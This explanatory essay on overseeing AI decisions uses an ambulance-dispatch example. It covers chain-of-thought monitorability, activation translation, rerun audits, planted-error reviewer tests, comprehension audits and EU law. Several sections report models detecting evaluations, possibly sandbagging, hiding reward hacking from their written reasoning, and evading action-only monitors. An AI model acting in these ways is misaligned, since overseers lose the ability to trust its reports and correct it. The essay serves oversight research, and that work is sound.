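Reruns are less informative if the system behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before release, found signs that this could happen. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated during 96% of the runs in one of the institute's tests, according to 凤凰网. A system could also underperform on purpose, and its scores alone would not distinguish this from a lack of skill.

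### What the system knew about its own action

To judge whether a decision was reasonable when it was made, an overseer needs to know what information the program had, including anything it worked out itself. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong overseer, B, who scores the output y of a weaker agent, A. B wants A to do as well as it can on B's objective, U. If A maximises its score, this works only if B's score estimates U(y) at least as well as A could. B can be smarter than A and still make a worse estimate, because A may have thought of something while choosing y that B did not.

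Suppose A has to fill in part of a Sudoku that has many solutions, and its answer is good if someone could complete the rest. A solves the whole puzzle and hands over some of the squares. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions B finds don't match A's squares, so B can't tell whether A's answer is part of a full solution. A computer could quickly search an ordinary grid for a solution that contains A's squares, but the search could take far too long on a large enough grid.

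A can solve this problem by showing B the full grid, which serves as a certificate. Arbital's other example is harder because A has to produce a picture of a cat with no hidden message in it, and B can't detect hidden messages. A commenter on the entry notes that there may be a short proof that such a picture is bad, but there is none that it is good, and asks how an overseer could draw out the arguments against an action. Debate might do this, because it rewards an opponent for finding them.

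A dispatch decision is like the cat picture in that the program can show Southgate had a shorter wait, but can't easily show that the wait was its only reason for choosing Southgate.

### Rewarding explanations

Christiano suggested training a system to explain its actions by adding a reward for informative explanations to the overseer's score for each action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the two rewards can conflict. Suppose a program writes essays, and the overseer gives a copied essay 10 points if the copying goes unnoticed but only 2 if the program reveals it. An informative explanation earns another 5. Training then favours hiding the copying, because revealing it earns only 7 points in total. The program may also learn to prefer essays that are easy to explain over better ones that are harder to explain.

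Saunders proposes that the overseer score the essay before reading the explanation, and reward the explanation only if it adds something new. A copied essay with an honest explanation would then earn 15 points the first time. After that, the overseer would know the trick, so a second copied essay would earn 2 points and its explanation would earn none.

This would make training slower, since the program is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation. Saunders also acknowledges that a program may learn a trick before it can explain it, and the overseer could not detect the problem until then. The scheme doesn't help if an explanation of one trick doesn't help the overseer recognise the next. Because every trick has to succeed once, the scheme is much better suited to practice essays than to decisions about real patients.

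### Testing whether written reasoning shows the real causes

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer rather than an explanation requested afterwards. This text can reveal an ordinary error. If the dispatch program writes that the road to Northgate is closed, the overseer can check the road. But the text may leave out what determined the choice.

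*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, describes three ways to test this using a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning:

1. **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the input and check whether the monitor can detect its effect in the reasoning.
2. **Process.** They use problems with known solution methods and check whether the reasoning shows that the model used a valid one.
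3. **Outcome.** They check whether the monitor can predict some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a test of its code.

The first test is easy to apply to a disputed decision, and the overseer doesn't need to know which hospital was the right choice. The overseer changes only the name of the company that owns Southgate and runs the program several times with each name. If the program mostly chooses Southgate with one name and Northgate with the other, but its reasoning is only about traffic, then the reasoning leaves out a cause of the decision.

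The paper scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it correctly passes, as *Monitoring Monitorability* explains. In terms of the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f, the score is

$$d\,(1-f)$$

A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.25. Like the two rates, the score doesn't depend on how common bad cases are.

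*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The leading models at the time were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The models succeeded in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases, and often continued to fail even after their reasoning mentioned the failure. This result is also reassuring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked would probably also struggle to hide a motive. But the test measured obedience to a user's instructions, which is only a rough substitute for measuring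 whether a model can hide something without being told to.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run, not used for any product, in which training acted directly on the written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

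Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the same period, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, but the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining. In a similar run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

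### Models that reason without writing it down

By late 2026, written reasoning had become less reliable as evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

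AISI tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Choosing a hospital is a different kind of task, but it would probably take a person less than 40 minutes of thought, so a model like Astra might weigh several considerations without mentioning any of them. If so, the absence of a reason from the model's written reasoning is weak evidence that it played no part in the decision.

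AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that recent models could leave specified content out of their reasoning more reliably when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models were also better at evading monitors that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but warns that several properties that make it possible are weakening.

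In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. This is a problem for overseers because improving text prediction is one of the main ways developers make models more capable.

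Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase the model's control over its written reasoning. In OpenAI's March study, one small model's control fell more than tenfold during such training, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the training. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the same in September. OpenAI said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional.

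### Translating internal activity into text

If a model doesn't write its reasons down, researchers can look for them in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates these numbers into ordinary language. One copy of the model being studied turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

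This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on in all three models tested. Anthropic used the tool when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked such findings with other methods, including changing the prompt. AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

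Asking the model why it made a decision is an unreliable way to tell a mistake from a different objective. An October 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found evidence that language models can observe some of their own internal states. But in a July 2026 study, summarised in RSS Parrot's feed of the same team's papers, Claude could report on only a small part of its internal activity. Much more of its processing was automatic, so even a sincere answer could miss the real cause of a decision.

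Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how models work internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now focuses more on research it expects to help safety work within about 18 months. Part of that work is investigating incidents, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. One reason Lindsey gives for Anthropic's change is that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less than they used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations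 directly.

Training doesn't guarantee that a translation is true, so in a disputed decision a translation is most useful as a lead to investigate. Suppose the translation for the Southgate trip mentions the company that owns the hospital. The description could be wrong, or the program could have encoded the owner's name without using it to make the choice. To check, the overseer can change the owner's name and run the decision again. If the choice changes consistently, the owner mattered, even if the translation tool is unreliable. The program may still have been pursuing the service's objective, because it may have learned from old records that this company's hospitals had shorter waits. To test that, the overseer can give the program the current waiting times for both hospitals and see whether the name still makes a difference.

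## Running an audit when the decision cannot be reproduced

Changing one detail and rerunning a decision, as in the test with the hospital's owner, works only if the overseer can recreate the original decision. Often they can't, because the service has since updated the program or nobody saved the waiting times it used. The overseer then has to rely on the surviving records and on people's reviews of many similar decisions. Those reviews are good evidence only if someone has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

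### What a rerun needs

To rerun an ambulance dispatch, an auditor needs records made at the time of the call:

- **Inputs.** These include the caller's address, the position of each ambulance and the waiting time at each hospital. A database that overwrites its waiting times every five minutes can't supply them later.
- **The program.** The auditor needs the exact version of the model, its instructions and its settings, including any time limit.
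- **The random seed.** This number determines the sequence of "random" choices a program makes, so the same seed gives the same sequence.
- **Tool results.** If the program looked up a traffic report, the auditor has to feed it the saved report and not let it fetch a new one.
- **The output.** This includes any scores the program gave to other ambulances, and whether a dispatcher changed its choice.

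With a conventional program, these records are usually enough to reproduce a decision. A language model may still give a different answer, partly because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A neural network adds many numbers, and the order can depend on how many other requests the computer is handling. When a model rates two words almost equally, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it writes, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

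The auditor should therefore rerun the decision many times and count the results. Suppose the program sent the north ambulance, which was 4 minutes slower than the south one. If 30 of 100 reruns also send the north ambulance, the program's choices delay the ambulance by about 1.2 minutes on average. If none do, either the original choice was a rare outcome or the log is missing something that affected it. A program that chose the north ambulance even 3% of the time would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 100 reruns.

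If a rerun matches the original, the records are probably complete enough for experiments. The match doesn't show that the decision was right, because the program would also repeat a systematic error. If no rerun is possible, the auditor can still compare the two ambulances' journey times, since the regret of an action doesn't depend on how the program chose it.

### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

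Airports can measure how well their security staff spot weapons, even though real weapons are rare. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records a hit. Otherwise it records a miss.

An ambulance service could do the same by including old decisions with known faults among the ones it sends for review. If it also included decisions it knows to be sound, it could measure how often reviewers raise false alarms.

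Suppose reviewers examine n decisions chosen at random and find no errors. If the program's error rate is p and the reviewers' detection rate is d, the chance of this happening is (1 − pd)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d} \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

| Share of errors the reviewers catch | Limit on the error rate after 300 decisions with no error found |
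|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 99% |

If nobody knows how often reviewers detect errors, auditors cannot put an upper limit on the error rate. Reviewers who never recognise an error would find nothing wrong with 300 decisions even if all 300 were wrong.

The detection rate is itself an estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be as low as 45%. Allowing for this uncertainty as well raises the limit from 1.7% to about 2.7%.

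The rate also applies only to errors like the planted ones. Reviewers might catch 90% of wrong addresses but only 20% of cases where the program misread the restocking log. The same 300 decisions would then give an upper bound of 1.1% on the rate of wrong addresses and 5% on the rate of misread logs.

Planting realistic errors is hardest when the decisions are beyond the reviewers' understanding. The errors have to come from cases with independently known answers, because if an overseer replaces the program's choice with one that looks worse, the replacement may actually be better.

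Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for the oversight of AI research, called oversight red-teaming. A company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its usual oversight would catch this. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), who describe the proposal in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that it mainly tests automated monitoring, not whether the people involved understand the work.

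### Reviewers who stop looking or lose the skill

A detection rate measured in January may be out of date by June, because the people checking a system can get worse at catching its mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make this worse. An agent may ask for approval so often that its user stops reading the requests. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

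Experts can miss a system's errors even when they have the right information. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without checking. Error rates were around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had enough information to catch the error.

Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Using AI impaired their understanding and their ability to read code and find faults in it, all of which a reviewer needs, without saving significant time on average. The experiments show that people learn less with AI, but not that experts lose skills they already have.

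Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They studied 224 organisations and compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The share of changes that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, it fell from about 50% to below 30%, though it fell less, to about 40%, in a fixed set of active projects.

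Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the 2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Over the same period, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Reviewers therefore seem to write about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The drop may be due more to the volume of work than to carelessness. Comments are also only a rough sign of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them.

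Complacency can be reduced. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, also cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found that people check an automated system more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots practise flying without autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and building deliberate pauses into the software. Continuing to plant errors would show whether these measures work. If reviewers' detection rate fell from 80% to 50%, a review of 300 decisions that found no errors would put the upper limit on the error rate at 2.0% instead of 1.2%.

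### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed that the leading AI companies use comprehension audits, which test people's understanding directly. Three of these companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Each audit covers one piece of research or development, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. It tests the people responsible for that work, however much of it AI did.

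The procedure resembles an oral examination:

1. Independent auditors with access to the company's code and records choose a piece of work, at random or because something suggests that nobody has looked at it closely.
2. They study it before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that the team can't cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains how the work was designed, what the software does, how it fails and what the results were. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.
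4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect, and a single critical gap is enough for a failure.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. A unit responsible for repeated failures would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals would face no discipline, because people who fear punishment have more reason to cheat.

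If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. This assumes that auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they recognised it only 60% of the time, they would need 29 audits for the same chance.

No company has tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature. They also discuss the risk that auditors are lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access, and recommend mandatory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

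Even a perfect score would not show that a particular decision was right. The audit requires no more explanation of a model's behavior than is normal in the industry, so the developers of a dispatch model could pass without knowing why it sent the north ambulance. But they would have to know what data it learned from and how it tends to fail, which would help an investigator decide what to test first.

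### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

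A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the system outputs. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators expect the reviewer to have the power to reverse the decision and know enough to assess the facts behind it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

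A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk, but the information the agency gave her suggested the opposite. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

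The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work this out by rerunning the program with one fact changed at a time, even if nobody understands its reasoning. If the customer learns that a different address would have led to approval, and the address on file is wrong, she has found a mistake. If all the facts are correct, the explanation doesn't tell her whether the score was a good prediction. (Whether an explanation reflects the real causes of a decision is a separate problem.)

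The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include programs for dispatching ambulances. Under the current rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

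These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as ambulance dispatch and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

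Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human made the final decision, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

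### Whether an overseer who can't judge decisions can comply

Some argue that an overseer who can't tell a good decision from a bad one can't meet these duties. The World Economic Forum article argues that a law can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when to. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to AI agents, which are designed to work largely without people. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act concentrates on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause over-reliance.

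The opposing view starts from the wording of Article 14, which requires overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, "as appropriate and proportionate", not to follow the reasoning behind each decision. A supervisor who knows that a dispatch program does badly during road closures can switch it off when roads close, and someone who handles complaints can correct a wrong address. The Court of Justice also asked for a simple account of how the company used the customer's data, which the company can give without understanding every calculation.

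The second view is convincing for stopping a system, correcting its data and explaining a result. It is much weaker when the facts on file are correct but someone contests the decision. The reviewer then has to judge the decision itself, and needs either expertise or one of the methods that don't require following the reasoning to tell errors from sound decisions. If a reviewer flags 10% of errors and 10% of sound decisions, the flags give no information about which decisions are wrong, however much authority the reviewer has.

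An organisation can find out whether its reviewers do better than that by giving them cases with known answers. However, Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum detection rate for them to meet. The amended Act also weakens the original training requirement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI sufficiently. They only have to support staff in developing that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.
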